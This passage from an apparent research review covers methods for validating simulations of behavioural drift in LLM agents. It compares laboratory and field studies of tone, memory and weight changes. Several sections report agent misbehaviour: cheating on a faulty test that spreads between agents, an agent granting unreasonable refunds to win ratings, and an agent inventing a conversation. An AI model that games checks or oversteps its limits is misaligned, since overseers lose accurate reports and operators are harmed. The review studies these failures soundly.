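Five signatures with ten ranges each would make 100,000 cells, which is why Chérel and colleagues suggest using only two or three measures. The number of outcomes found also depends on the size of the cells. When the search stops finding new outcomes, either there are none left or the remaining ones are very hard to reach, and the researcher can't tell which. For the city model, each run took about 40 seconds and the whole search took about 400,000 hours of computing, spread over thousands of machines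 for a week. A search on that scale is possible for a mathematical model of drift, but hardly for live agents that work through hundreds of sessions in every run. For those, the batch of varied runs has to serve as a rough substitute.

### Comparison with a protocol for agent-based simulation

Troost, Huber and colleagues (2023) published a twelve-step protocol for agent-based simulations in *How to keep it adequate*. They define validation as examining every premise on which a conclusion from the simulation depends. The modeller therefore has to justify the question, the data, the structure of the model and the method of comparison, and carry the uncertainty from each step into the next, rather than only check the simulation after building and tuning it.

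The protocol of Troost and colleagues, like the signature method, starts with the purpose and derives the required precision from it. They also ask whether the result has to be accurate in absolute terms or only relative to other simulated options. If an operator only wants to know which of two memory policies causes less drift, a simulation that gets the final level of drift wrong may still be useful, as long as the error doesn't change the order of the two policies.

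The protocol requires two checks before any comparison that a modeller using the signature method can easily skip. The first is whether the observed cases represent the situation of interest. A match from last year, for instance, may no longer hold if the operator has since changed the model or the tools. The second is whether the competing explanations predict different observations. If they all predict the same onset, rate and plateau, more data on those features will not help the modeller choose between them.

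The protocol is less specific about the comparison itself. Troost and colleagues treat pattern-oriented modelling as one of several options, suitable when the modeller knows which regularities the model should reproduce but not how its errors are distributed. They don't prescribe particular patterns, and they acknowledge that any threshold for a "sufficient" fit is subjective or conventional unless it follows from the research question. The five signatures and their bands supply this detail for drift. Troost and colleagues also describe their protocol as a hypothesis that still needs practical testing.

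One of their examples shows that a simulation can be useful without matching reality. In a hypothetical study of climate change, every simulated farmer plans perfectly and gets help from neighbours. Real farmers do worse, so the simulation would fail a comparison with real incomes. But if even these ideal farmers run out of food, real ones almost certainly will too. If the ideal farmers do well, we can't infer how real ones would do.

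The same reasoning can apply to drift. Suppose a laboratory puts an agent under much stronger pressure than any user would, and the agent doesn't drift. That is some evidence that the deployed agent won't drift under the same kind of pressure, even though the simulated conditions are unrealistic. The researcher has to show separately that the laboratory pressure is stronger and that the run was long enough. If the agent does drift, the result doesn't show whether or when the deployed agent would.

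## Using the signatures to tell causes of drift apart

A simulation can match a deployment's drift curve closely and still drift for a different reason. Modellers use the term equifinality when different mechanisms produce the same observed result. This matters because each cause needs its own remedy.

Rath offers three explanations for one simulated decline. The agents' history may fill up with irrelevant material, their work may move away from anything in the model's training data, or their own outputs may return as later inputs, so that small errors compound. All three explanations predict a decline that grows with the number of interactions, so researchers can't tell them apart from the curve. Interventions could help distinguish them. If unfamiliar work is the cause, a fresh agent should do badly on the late tasks at once. If irrelevant material is the cause, the decline should persist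 when the researcher replaces the history with equally long irrelevant text. If the agents' own errors are the cause, the same replacement should remove the decline.

### Five causes and their predicted profiles

The table applies the same reasoning to five possible causes of drift. Its entries are predictions derived from how each cause would work, and some have stronger evidence than others. "Copies" are identical agents that start from the same state and work under the same conditions.

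| Cause | Onset | Direction | Rate and saturation | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The current conversation changes the agent's register (its tone and manner) | early, within the first session | same in all copies | fast rise, quick plateau | disappears when the operator clears the conversation |
| Stored memories reinforce themselves | delayed until the agent stores and reuses entries | follows the content of the memories | grows while new entries build on old ones | survives a cleared conversation, disappears with the memory |
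| Somebody changes the weights | at the update or during training | same in all copies of that version | jump after one update, growth under continued training | survives both resets |
| Agents imitate one another | after contact with an agent that behaves this way | towards the copied behaviour | S-shaped across a group, flat once most agents have seen it | disappears in an isolated agent with a cleared conversation |
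| Behaviour wanders at random | no definite start | differs from copy to copy | average near zero, growing spread | depends on where the agent stores the changes |

A model rereads the conversation before every answer, so the conversation can affect its manner almost immediately. Drift through memory takes longer because the agent has to store a memory, retrieve it and act on it before the result can form the basis of another.

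Random wandering is easy to mistake for directed drift. Suppose that every week adds a random change to an agent's behaviour, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 2 points, and that the agent's memory preserves each change. After $t$ weeks, the standard deviation across copies is

$$2\sqrt{t},$$

which is 4 points after 4 weeks, 8 after 16 and 12 after 36. The average across copies stays near zero. But a researcher who records only each copy's distance from its starting point, ignoring the sign, gets an average of about $1.6\sqrt{t}$. That curve rises quickly and then slows, much like an approach to a plateau.

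With 20 copies, the standard error of the average in week 36 is 2.7 points, so an average shift of more than about 5 points would suggest a shared cause. A single deployed agent has no spread to measure, and its path can look like steady drift in one direction by chance. Direct evidence of wandering is scarce. Even Kong and colleagues, who recorded 1,000-round conversations, had only three runs per model, too few to measure how a spread grows.

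### Evidence on conversations, memories and weights

The early shift that Ding and colleagues found in coding sessions fits the profile of a conversation effect. When they replaced the session with shuffled real work or an unrelated real session, the model's register changed about as much as it did with the original. Text without meaningful content did not have this effect. The shift therefore doesn't depend on one session's particular history, as it would if a specific error or preference had slowly built up.

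*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence on memory as a cause of drift. The researchers simulated a customer service agent for 100 rounds, let it store its past actions along with customers' ratings, and gave it ten test queries every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when its safety suddenly collapsed. According to the logs, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60 and received a high rating. It then began to treat refunds as a way to get high ratings. In a related test with handwritten memories, the models gave no unsafe answers when they had no memories.

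The delayed onset and the role of memory fit the prediction, but it is less clear whether the growth does. Shao and colleagues describe a sudden change triggered by one incident, whereas the prediction in the table is growth as entries accumulate. Ten queries every ten rounds are also too few to distinguish a jump from a rise over several rounds.

An agent's memories can determine the direction in which it drifts. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* gave agents memories of a user's traits, such as impatience or concern about costs, and then tasks to which those traits did not apply. Across eight models, agents chose worse tool settings 38 to 83 percent of the time with these memories and 5 to 12 percent of the time with neutral ones. A researcher who suspects that memory is causing drift can therefore give a copy of the agent different memories and check whether it drifts in a different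 direction.

*More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes how stored errors could reinforce themselves. An agent derives a faulty rule from its past work and follows it. The record of the resulting work then leads it to derive the same rule again. Deleting the original rule leaves the records and any later rules in place, so the error can return. An operator who clears only part of the memory could see the error return and wrongly conclude that the weights have changed.

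The evidence for this loop is indirect. Wang and colleagues found associations between older and newer rules and compared task success under different kinds of memory. Storing rules alongside records of past work lowered success in seven of nine combinations of model and benchmark. On simulated science tasks, Llama-4-Scout's success rate fell from 20.0 to 7.2 percent, but Gemma-4-31B's rose from 51.7 to 56.3 percent.

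Memories can also change without any new actions by the agent. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) illustrates, but does not measure, how a user's mild preference can become stronger in memory each time a system rewrites its summary, until the agent acts against what the user wanted. This process would produce nearly the same profile as the loop that Wang and colleagues describe: a delayed onset, growth, and recovery when the operator clears the memory. To separate the two, a researcher could let the system keep rewriting its summaries while the agent does no work. If the preference in memory still grows stronger, rewriting alone is enough to cause the change.

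The rate of drift is a poor way to tell whether memory or changes to the weights caused it. Shao and colleagues trained two small Qwen models for 200 steps on tasks that the models had generated themselves, and the share of safe answers, measured every ten steps, declined gradually. They contrast this with the sudden change caused by memory, but Schreiber and Goldstein saw misalignment rise sharply during fine-tuning, which also changes the weights.

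Clearing the memory is a better test. Tallam proposes comparing two agents with the original prompt, only one of which keeps its memory, to measure how much of the drift depends on the memory.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) provides the best evidence on imitation, from 17 preregistered experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The instructions forbade special treatment of test inputs and required agents to report tasks they could not complete. An agent cheated if it wrote code to pass the faulty test.

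The agents' weights were the same in every condition. Agents working alone cheated 7 percent of the time. In teams that shared a record of their submissions, 94 percent cheated after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, compared with 4 percent when the record contained only honest work.

Vaid then built networks of 256 agents, planted one cheater in each and showed every agent the latest code of its six neighbours. On one problem, the share of cheating agents rose from 11 percent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 percent three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for the rest. This matches the prediction that onset follows exposure. But on a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so exposure to a cheat does not always lead to cheating.

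The effect also weakened when a new agent took over. Within the same conversation, 70 percent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on a new problem, compared with 32 percent of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent received only its predecessor's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 percent. Most of the effect therefore seems to have depended on the conversation, although notes that preserve more of the cheat might pass on more of the effect.

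Agents can appear to imitate one another when their behavior has a shared cause. In the first round, before there was anything to copy, 33 percent of the agents in teams cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions stating that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests. Among agents with an empty record, 30 of 68 single agents given that sentence cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents in teams not given it. If an operator added such a sentence to every agent's instructions on the same day, cheating would rise across the whole group and could look contagious. Unlike imitation, a shared instruction affects agents whether or not they have seen an example of cheating.

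Agents can also learn from their neighbours' failures. When six honest teammates had all failed the faulty test, 14 percent of agents cheated without having seen anyone cheat, compared with none when the record was empty. A researcher who counted only how often cheating followed contact with others would mistake these cases for imitation.

### Which causes the signatures can separate

The five causes form ten pairs. The table gives the simplest test that should separate each pair if only one cause is at work.

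| | Memories | Weights | Imitation | Wandering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Conversation** | clear the conversation | clear the conversation | compare onset with exposure | compare copies |
| **Memories** | | clear the memory | isolate the agent and clear its conversation | compare copies |
| **Weights** | | | isolate the agent and clear its conversation | compare copies |
| **Imitation** | | | | compare copies |

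Reversibility separates five of the pairs, direction across copies separates four, and the timing of exposure separates the last. Rate and saturation are not needed for any pair. They can still help determine whether a simulation is accurate, but a slow rise, a jump or a plateau can each have several causes.

A field record is usually one agent's drift curve, with no experiments. At best, it can distinguish a conversation effect from the other four causes in the table, because only a conversation effect predicts an early rise to a plateau. It can't distinguish those four from one another. Even an early plateau can mislead if somebody updated the model just before the first measurement. Dated logs of updates and of contacts between agents would resolve some of these cases without any experiment.

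Suppose a researcher considers self-reinforcing memories and changed weights equally likely as the cause of drift in a deployment. The observed onset, rate and final level would occur in 80 percent of cases caused by memories and 70 percent of cases caused by changed weights. This evidence raises the probability of the memory explanation only from 50 to 53 percent, since 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.7) is 0.53. The researcher then clears the memory of a copy, and the copy recovers. If a copy would recover 90 percent of the time when memories are the cause and 5 percent of the time when changed weights are, the probability rises to 95 percent. The 53 and 95 percent figures assume that one of the two explanations is correct.

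Causes can also combine. An agent may copy a cheat from a teammate, store it in memory as a successful method and later provide it as training data for the next model, so that drift that began as imitation ends up in the weights. Vaid leaves open whether cheats that enter a shared memory or a training set have lasting effects. If one agent in a group starts cheating by chance and the others copy it, the whole group drifts in the same direction. To detect this, a researcher needs several separate groups, because agents within one group are not independent.

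### Rules that nobody wrote

Ecologists could swap the rules in their fish and trout models because they had written those rules. A language model learns its rules in training, and nobody can replace its rule for responding to a teammate with another. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* calls this a qualitative departure from classical agent-based models. In those models, equifinality means uncertainty about which explicit rule or parameter value is right, and modellers can reduce it by filtering. With language models, a faulty mechanism can produce plausible overall results, and nobody can test that mechanism directly.

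Researchers can still replace what surrounds the model. Vaid showed agents the same cheat and changed only what the record said about it. In one experiment, 96 percent of agents copied the cheat when the record marked it as accepted. The share fell to 68 percent when Vaid added one line reporting that an audit had reversed the acceptance. This is close to the ecologists' method, and it works for causes outside the model, such as memories, instructions and contact with other agents.

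It is less effective at explaining how the model turns that input into behaviour. Vaid considers two explanations for the copying. The accepted label may act as permission, or the teammate's code may supply a working method. The effect of the label supports the permission explanation, but most agents also copied cheats marked as rejected, which suggests the method matters too. An operator can act on either finding without knowing how the model combines them.

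*From the Fluency Fallacy* also proposes a test of whether interaction between agents explains a group's behaviour. The researcher replaces the language-model agents with simple ones that make each choice as often as the originals did but ignore one another, then uses an equivalence test to check whether the overall pattern stays the same. If it does, interaction does not explain the pattern. In Vaid's networks, independent agents that cheat 30 percent of the time would reproduce the overall share of cheating but not the gap between 44 and 2 percent, because they would ignore their neighbours' behaviour. The test therefore depends on choosing a pattern that interaction should affect.

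### Weak validation in simulations of people

Most criticism of simulations built from language models concerns models that stand in for people. *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) reviewed 35 papers that use such simulations. Fifteen validated their simulation only subjectively, such as by judging whether the agents seemed believable or resembled a known social pattern. In 22, subjective validation was the only main method. None adequately tested how much the results depended on the simulation's settings, and most relied on a single run. The review's search ended in March 2025, so it describes an early stage of the field.

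Larooij and Törnberg also object that papers often validate features unrelated to their claims. For example, some social media simulations are meant to show how a platform's algorithm affects users, but their validation compares the style of simulated and real posts. A drift study that measures only tone has the same problem if its claims are about actions.

In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) show that an apparently trivial setting can greatly change a simulation's results. They had models play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. They described the same player's character in prose, as a list or as a table of keywords, and ran each version 30 times. Changing the format shifted GPT-5.2's cooperation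 rate by up to 76 percentage points, but the format change that produced this shift moved another model's rate by only 1 point.

They argue that the checks should become stricter as claims become stronger. A simulation that only suggests a hypothesis needs modest checks, but one meant to explain a mechanism should give similar results when the prompts, memory format, interaction rules and measures change. For example, a researcher who blames stored memories for drift could store the same memories as prose, a list and a table. If changing the format moves the start of drift from week 12 to week 25, the format is part of the cause.

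In drift simulations, however, sensitivity to format is not always a fault. If the deployed agent is equally sensitive, a simulation that gives the same result in every format would be wrong. The researcher should then use the deployment's exact format and limit the claim to that format.

### When the laboratory runs the deployed model

A good reply to much of this criticism is that a drift simulation can run the same model that the operator has deployed, whereas a simulation of people needs evidence that a language model behaves like a person. Running the deployed model resembles an experiment with real trout in an artificial stream, where nobody has to write rules for how the trout behave. The researcher then has to validate only the environment (the tasks, tools, users and other agents) and the compression of months into days.

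Compression can change the cause of drift even if the environment is otherwise right. Suppose a deployed agent has one session a day for 200 working days and rewrites its memory every night, and each rewrite strengthens a stored preference by 1 percent. The preference ends up about 7.3 times as strong ($1.01^{200}$). If a laboratory run uses the same model and the same 200 sessions but rewrites the memory only after every twentieth session, the preference strengthens by about 10 percent ($1.01^{10}$). The run has almost removed the repeated rewriting that causes the drift in deployment.

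The reply also fails if the model changes. When Ding and colleagues tested newer models in September 2026, Claude Opus 5 shifted by 1.20 points on their 0-to-3 scale, GPT-6 hardly shifted, and Claude Fable 5.1 was in between. A simulation that was accurate for one model may therefore be useless after an upgrade.

Differences between tools are another difficulty. On the same model, sessions from the coding tool Claude Code produced about twice as much drift as sessions from its competitor Codex CLI. The sessions came from different projects, so the tools may not fully explain the difference, but a researcher can't assume that one tool's history can substitute for another's. Which model wrote the history may matter too. Ding and colleagues compared 23 models by having them all read a session that Claude had produced, and they note that they did not test how each model drifts in response to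 its own work.

Real users are the hardest part of the environment to reproduce, and researchers often replace them with language models, which brings back the problem of simulating people. Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* that language models tend to act as an "average persona". In a number-choosing game, GPT-4's most common choices matched those of human players, but it chose less common numbers far less often than they did. Fewer than half of the 21 studies Wu and colleagues reviewed measured how much the simulated people varied, and most of those that did found less variation than among real people.

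A simulation with too few unusual users could miss the kind of drift that Shao and colleagues observed after a single refund. Suppose one in 100 real customers demands an unreasonable refund, but only one in 1,000 simulated customers does. Over 100 interactions, the agent has a 63 percent chance of meeting at least one such customer in the deployment and a 10 percent chance in the laboratory. If one such incident is enough to start the drift, most laboratory runs of that length will show none, even with the right model, tools and memory.

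## Laboratory drift compared with long coding sessions

No public dataset follows identical agents for months and probes them at regular intervals. The closest substitute is *ContextEcho*, a collection of 57 donated working sessions from Ding and colleagues. It can stand in for the target deployment because its people, tasks and tool outputs are real. The match is imperfect because each session covers hours of interaction instead of months, and most of the models that answered the probes had not done the work in the sessions.

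### How models answered after real sessions

In April and May 2026, Ding and colleagues tested 23 models on a single session of 9,643 steps, where a step is one message from the user or the agent. They probed 22 of the models at 12 points and one at a single point. Between July and September, they tested fewer models on many sessions, including Claude Sonnet 5 on all 57 sessions that 29 volunteers donated. Of these, 32 came from Claude Code and 25 from Codex CLI, with between 28 and 2,484 user turns each.

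At each point, a copy of the session received five personal questions about coding, such as which programming language the model likes best. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded each answer from 0 (a personal answer without reservations) to 3 (a typical assistant's reply that it has no preferences). The drift gap is the average score after filler text minus the average score after the real session. In the single session, 17 of the 23 models had a gap of at least 0.30. Among the models measured at all 12 points, the gap ranged from −0.15 for Command R7B to 0.83 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Nemotron Super 120B.

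On a longer list of 25 questions, the gap in six models that drifted was 0.63 for questions about the model's relationship with the user and 0.42 for questions about its preferences, but only 0.09 for questions about its identity. Factual questions, such as the product of 7 and 8, produced no gap in 21 of the 22 models tested. The drifted models therefore sound more personal, but they still identify themselves as AI and get simple facts right.

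Ding and colleagues also asked the models for a single computer command with no other text. Four Claude models followed this instruction 17.5 to 52.9 percentage points less often after real sessions than after filler. Claude Opus 4.1 had the smallest drop. Its answers to the personal questions had not drifted, so a study that used only those questions would have recorded no drift for this model.

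### Onset within the first 25 steps

To find when drift began, Ding and colleagues measured four Claude models at eight early steps, with 25 answers per model at each step. The table gives the drift gap at six of those steps. For the three models that drifted, the 95 percent intervals extend about 0.4 to 0.5 points on either side.

| Step | Sonnet 4.5 | Sonnet 4.6 | Haiku 4.5 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
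| 1 | 0.68 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.64 | −0.08 |
| 25 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.80 | −0.08 |
| 100 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 1.00 | −0.24 |
| 500 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.12 |
| 1,500 | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.80 | −0.12 |

Sonnet 4.5 had drifted by the first measurement. Sonnet 4.6 began drifting between steps 5 and 25. Haiku 4.5 had drifted by step 5, but its reading at step 1 is too uncertain to show whether the drift had already begun. In an earlier pilot with five answers per point, that reading was 0.60, which would have counted as immediate onset. With 25 answers, it was 0.24.

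The rise was too fast for these measurements to show its shape. The readings for Sonnet 4.6 average 0.78 from step 25 to step 1,500, so the model passed the halfway mark of 0.39 between steps 5 and 25. The rise could have been a jump or a steep curve, but either way it took less than 0.3 percent of the session.

Sonnet 4.5, the agent that had worked in this session, had the earliest onset of the four Claude models. Familiarity with its own style might explain the early onset, but one session is too little evidence to tell.

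### A plateau that compaction did not reset

In the 57 sessions, Ding and colleagues measured Sonnet 5 at ten evenly spaced times. Drift was present at the first measurement and declined slightly afterwards. The gap averaged 0.165 points and was 0.041 points higher in the first third of a session than in the last third (95 percent interval 0.002 to 0.078). This is good evidence against a steady growth in drift.

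However, the model received only a fixed-length stretch of text at each point instead of the whole history, which could hide a slow build-up. When Ding and colleagues repeated the measurement with full histories, the gap changed by 0.01 from beginning to end, but the interval ran from −0.17 to 0.18. Drift could therefore have doubled over a session without this test detecting it.

The level of the plateau is much less certain than its shape. Five AI judges graded Sonnet 5's answers, and their average gaps ranged from −0.116 to 0.166, so even whether the model seems to have become more or less personal depends on the judge. The pooled gap is 0.037, about 1 percent of the scale. The judges' scores consistently show more drift in Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 than in Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8. A judge's constant preference for one style would move the whole curve up or down without changing its shape, so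 the choice of judge should affect the timing of drift less than its level.

The choice of control matters even more. The gap was 0.20 points when the control was meaningless filler and 0.68 when it was a fresh conversation. So about 70 percent of the change a user would notice relative to a fresh conversation also appears when the model has read only filler. A laboratory run that used fresh conversations as its control would seem to produce more than three times as much drift as a field study that used filler, even if the agents behaved identically.

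Coding tools regularly carry out compaction, replacing the older part of a long conversation with a summary. Across 169 compactions in 42 sessions, the gap changed by an average of −0.03 points, with an interval from −0.074 to 0.019. Ding and colleagues had chosen ±0.08 as the largest change they would treat as negligible, so the result passes their equivalence test. But 0.08 is almost half of Sonnet 5's average gap. The test therefore rules out a full reset, but the data are still compatible with compaction removing 45 percent of the drift.

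### A reminder that overshoots

Ding and colleagues then inserted an exchange of about 78 tokens that reminded the model that it is an AI assistant without aesthetic preferences and demonstrated a terse answer. Scores on the personal questions rose almost to the maximum. The table gives the averages over the 12 points in the long session and the recovered fraction calculated from them.

| Model | After filler | After the session | After the session and reminder | Recovered fraction |
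|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 2.23 | 1.40 | 2.88 | 1.8 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 2.38 | 1.67 | 3.00 | 1.9 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 1.47 | 0.83 | 3.00 | 3.4 |
| Opus 4.1 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 2.77 | no drift to remove |

All three fractions are well above 1, so the reminder made the models more formal than they had been without drift. It had the same effect on Opus 4.1, which had not drifted. This is unsurprising, since telling a model that it has no preferences, as the reminder does, also tells it how to answer a question about its favourite language. The reminder controls an agent's tone effectively, but its success is weak evidence about whether the original drift was reversible.

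Unrelated exchanges helped too. In ten sessions with Sonnet 5, the average score was 1.54 without any insertion, between 1.90 and 2.16 after placebos with the same structure (such as a request to convert kilometres to metres), and 2.91 after the reminder. Some of the effect is therefore a general reset from any fresh, well-structured exchange, and the rest comes from the reminder's content.

For strict output formats, a placebo initially helped at least as much as the reminder. Sonnet 5 passed 82 percent of format tests after a real session, 95 percent immediately after the reminder and 97 percent immediately after a placebo. A hundred messages later, the reminder's advantage had shrunk from 12.9 percentage points to 3.3, and the placebo's had disappeared. The reminder's effect on tone did not decay in this way over the same number of messages.

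### Scripted conversations in the laboratory

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known early laboratory study, *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*. They gave each of two copies of LLaMA2-chat-70B its own system prompt, such as an instruction to answer only in French, and had them talk to each other for eight rounds. To measure drift after a given round, they replaced the other speaker's message with a test question and scored the answer with a small program. Like the use of copies in *ContextEcho*, this method left the conversation itself unchanged.

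Across 200 conversations, the models gradually stopped following their own instructions and began to follow the other speaker's. Li and colleagues suspected that the model pays less attention to its system prompt as the conversation grows, so they tried repeating the prompt or increasing the attention it receives. Both methods reduced drift, but they were in place from the start of the conversation, so the experiment tested only whether they prevent drift, not whether they reverse it.

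Lu and colleagues found that coding kept a model's activations near the assistant end, while emotional or philosophical conversations did not. They used 100 scripted conversations for each of four subjects, each up to 15 turns long, with AI models playing the users.

The latest user message explained 53 to 77 percent of the variation in where the next answer fell between the default assistant and other characters, but only 10 percent of the variation in how far the model moved from its previous position. Much of this movement therefore looks like a response to the current message, although earlier turns also influence what the user writes next. If so, the models should return to the assistant end as soon as the user asks for a checklist. Lu and colleagues did not test this, so it isn't clear whether the change lasts long enough to count as drift.

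The paper tests another preventive safeguard, which pushes the activations back whenever they fall below a typical level. It reduced harmful answers to a set of manipulative prompts by nearly 60 percent without making the model less capable.

### Where the numbers in *Agent Drift* come from

All of Rath's drift figures come from simulations, with agents modelled on the behaviour of GPT-4 and Claude 3. In the limitations section, however, Rath refers to data from financial services and to "observation windows" of up to 18 months. Someone who read that section first could easily mistake the simulation results for observations of real systems.

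Two details make the simulated onset hard to compare with other results. Rath treats the first 20 interactions as the baseline, which would hide drift as early as Sonnet 4.5's. The reported median onset of 73 interactions is also hard to reconcile with the prevalence, since only about 40 percent of the workflows had drifted by interaction 500. If both figures used the same definition of drift, the median for all workflows would be later than 500. Rath uses thresholds of 0.85, 0.75 and 0.70 in different parts of the analysis, so the two figures probably refer to different events.

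Rath's simulation also did not test recovery, because the groups with countermeasures started at a stability index of 0.93 or 0.94, before any substantial drift. After 200 interactions, the index had fallen to 0.67 without countermeasures and to between 0.81 and 0.89 with them.

### The five signatures side by side

| Signature | Ding and colleagues: real coding sessions | Li and colleagues: two chatbots | Lu and colleagues: scripted conversations | Rath: computer model |
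|---|---|---|---|---|
| Onset | by step 1, 5 or 25 in three models, none in a fourth | within 8 rounds, not dated | within 15 turns in two subjects, not dated | median of 73 interactions |
| Direction | more personal tone, longer answers, more format errors | away from the model's own instructions, towards the other speaker's | away from the default assistant in therapy and philosophy, hardly any change in coding | lower stability on all groups of measures |
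| Rate | most of the rise within 25 steps | gradual, no half-time | no half-time | 0.08 per 50 interactions, later 0.19 |
| Saturation | early plateau, slight decline | not measured | not measured | no plateau |
| Reversibility | no full reset by compaction, overshoot after a reminder | not measured | not measured | not measured |

Nobody fixed acceptance bands before seeing these results, so the comparison can only identify large mismatches and missing measurements.

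### Why slow accumulation fails

A simulation could start with zero drift and increase it in a straight line to 0.33 points by the end of the session. Its average would be 0.165 points, the same as Sonnet 5's in the real sessions, so comparing only the averages would show a perfect match, even though drift in the real sessions declined slightly. If that decline is also roughly straight, the root-mean-square error between the two curves is 0.11 points on a three-point scale, which sounds negligible.

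Average drift rises over the session in the simulation but falls slightly in the real sessions. The simulated average is 0.055 in the first third and 0.275 in the last third, a difference of −0.22 (first third minus last third). In the real sessions the difference was 0.04, with an interval of 0.002 to 0.078, which excludes anything close to −0.22. Changing the speed-up factor doesn't remove the mismatch, because a line that rises from zero still rises when the time axis is stretched or compressed.

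An operator who relied on this simulation would make the wrong decision. According to the simulation, clearing the conversation ten times per session would keep drift below a tenth of its final level. But if a cleared conversation behaves like a new one, Sonnet 4.6 would drift again within 25 steps of each reset, which is the first 3 percent of each interval between resets in a 9,643-step session.

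This rejection depends on averaging many sessions. The width of the published interval suggests that the difference between the first and last third has a standard deviation of about 0.15 across sessions. The next session's difference should therefore fall between about −0.25 and 0.34, and a single run of slow accumulation would fall within that range. A researcher with only one real session and one simulated run could not tell the two shapes apart for this model.

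The average level is an even weaker test for Sonnet 5. Session averages have a standard deviation of 0.11, which gives a band of −0.06 to 0.39. A simulation with no drift would fall inside that band, so a match on level would be almost no evidence that a simulation reproduces Sonnet 5's drift. For Qwen3-32B, an open model that drifted in all 57 sessions by an average of 0.47, the same calculation gives roughly 0.34 to 0.60. That band excludes zero, so a match would provide some evidence.

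The simulated decline in Rath speeds up, so it matches the early plateau in the coding sessions even less closely than a straight line would. The two studies measure different behaviours, though. The mismatch shows that Rath's model poorly simulates how a coding agent's tone changes. It does not show whether the model describes teams of agents in a finance department, for which there is no field record to compare.

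### Comparisons that remain undecided

The gradual decline in Li and colleagues may be consistent with the coding sessions, although it looks like another mismatch. Eight rounds amount to 16 messages, and Sonnet 4.6's onset was between steps 5 and 25, so the whole laboratory experiment could fall within the early rise seen in the coding sessions. Testing this would require continuing the chatbot conversations for a few hundred rounds to see whether the curve levels off.

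Two of the three models that Lu and colleagues tested also appear in *ContextEcho*, so their coding results can be compared more closely. Llama 3.3 70B stayed close to the assistant in scripted coding conversations, and its gap in the long real session was −0.03, so the laboratory and field results agree. Qwen3-32B also stayed close to the assistant in the scripted conversations, but it drifted in every real session.

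Either the scripted conversations lack something that real coding sessions contain, or the two instruments measure different things. Some evidence supports the second explanation. When Ding and colleagues artificially moved Qwen's activations back towards the assistant end after a coding session, its answers to the personal questions did not recover. The timing also differs. Lu and colleagues read the activations while the model was helping with code, whereas Ding and colleagues interrupted the work to ask about something else. A model could remain a conventional assistant during the task and still answer the interruption in a chatty way.

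None of the three laboratory studies let an agent drift and then tried to undo it, so we cannot reach a full verdict on any of them without evidence of reversibility. Two of the three also lack the saturation results needed for a full verdict. The onset comparison is incomplete on both sides, because Sonnet 4.5 had already drifted at the first measurement and neither conversation study identified when drift began.

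One experiment could fill most of these cells. A researcher could generate artificial coding sessions for Sonnet 4.6 and ask the same five questions at the same eight early steps, with filler as the control. The same reminder and placebos could follow in both sets of sessions. Because both sets would be measured the same way, any difference would have to come from the sessions.

### Deployments that last for months

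Several deployments have run much longer than the coding sessions. Their records contain dated changes in behaviour, but nobody designed them to measure drift.

The AI Village, a public project run by AI Digest, gives each of its agents a computer, a memory and access to a group chat. It assigned 16 goals to 19 models between April and December 2025 (Tekofsky, *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*). Researchers can download more than a year of the agents' activity (Binksmith, *How the AI Village works*). Each agent condenses its notes after about 40 actions and then starts a new session (AI Digest, 2026), so the memory provides natural checkpoints.

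The most useful case for drift is Gemini 2.5 Pro, which by 2026 had run for more than 1,427 hours. In 2025 it spent two weeks treating its own misplaced clicks as evidence that it was trapped, and published a plea for help. The organisers repaired its computer and talked to it until the behaviour stopped. AI Village's *Saving Gemini* describes a similar belief returning in 2026, when the agent wrote a manifesto about an adversary in its system. This time the organisers asked the other agents to help. AI Digest's *Help Gemini 2.5 Pro!* (2026) reports that the agent had been stuck for weeks, then ran network tests and withdrew the theory within an afternoon.

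Researchers could extract from this record the date of the first suspicious note, the direction of the change, the recovery time and the relapse after the first intervention. They could also count suspicious notes each week to estimate a rate and look for a plateau, but only while the goal stayed the same, and the organisers usually set a new goal every one to four weeks. The organisers also changed the running hours and the instructions.

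A more serious limitation is that each model has only one instance with one memory. Tekofsky asks whether a fresh Gemini would have developed the same pattern, but the record can't show this. Researchers could test it while the model is still available by giving the saved memory to several new copies and withholding it from others. Repeating a goal is not enough. The Village ran its 2025 fundraiser again in 2026, but with newer models, and AI Digest's *More capable AI, less money raised* warns that this was not a laboratory experiment that isolates differences.

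In Project Vend, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office. The shop's accounts are valuable because they record the agent's behavior without anyone having to probe it. When an employee pointed out that a staff discount made little sense if nearly all the customers were staff, the agent announced that it would abolish discount codes. It was offering them again within days, which gives an approximate date for a clear relapse after a corrective message.

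The agent running the same shop drifted suddenly and recovered for unknown reasons. On 31 March 2025 it invented a conversation with a nonexistent employee of a supplier, and by the next morning it was promising to deliver goods in person, wearing a blazer. It returned to normal after it noticed that it was April Fool's Day and invented a meeting to explain the confusion. Without copies of the agent from that night, researchers can't tell whether the episode would have ended anyway.

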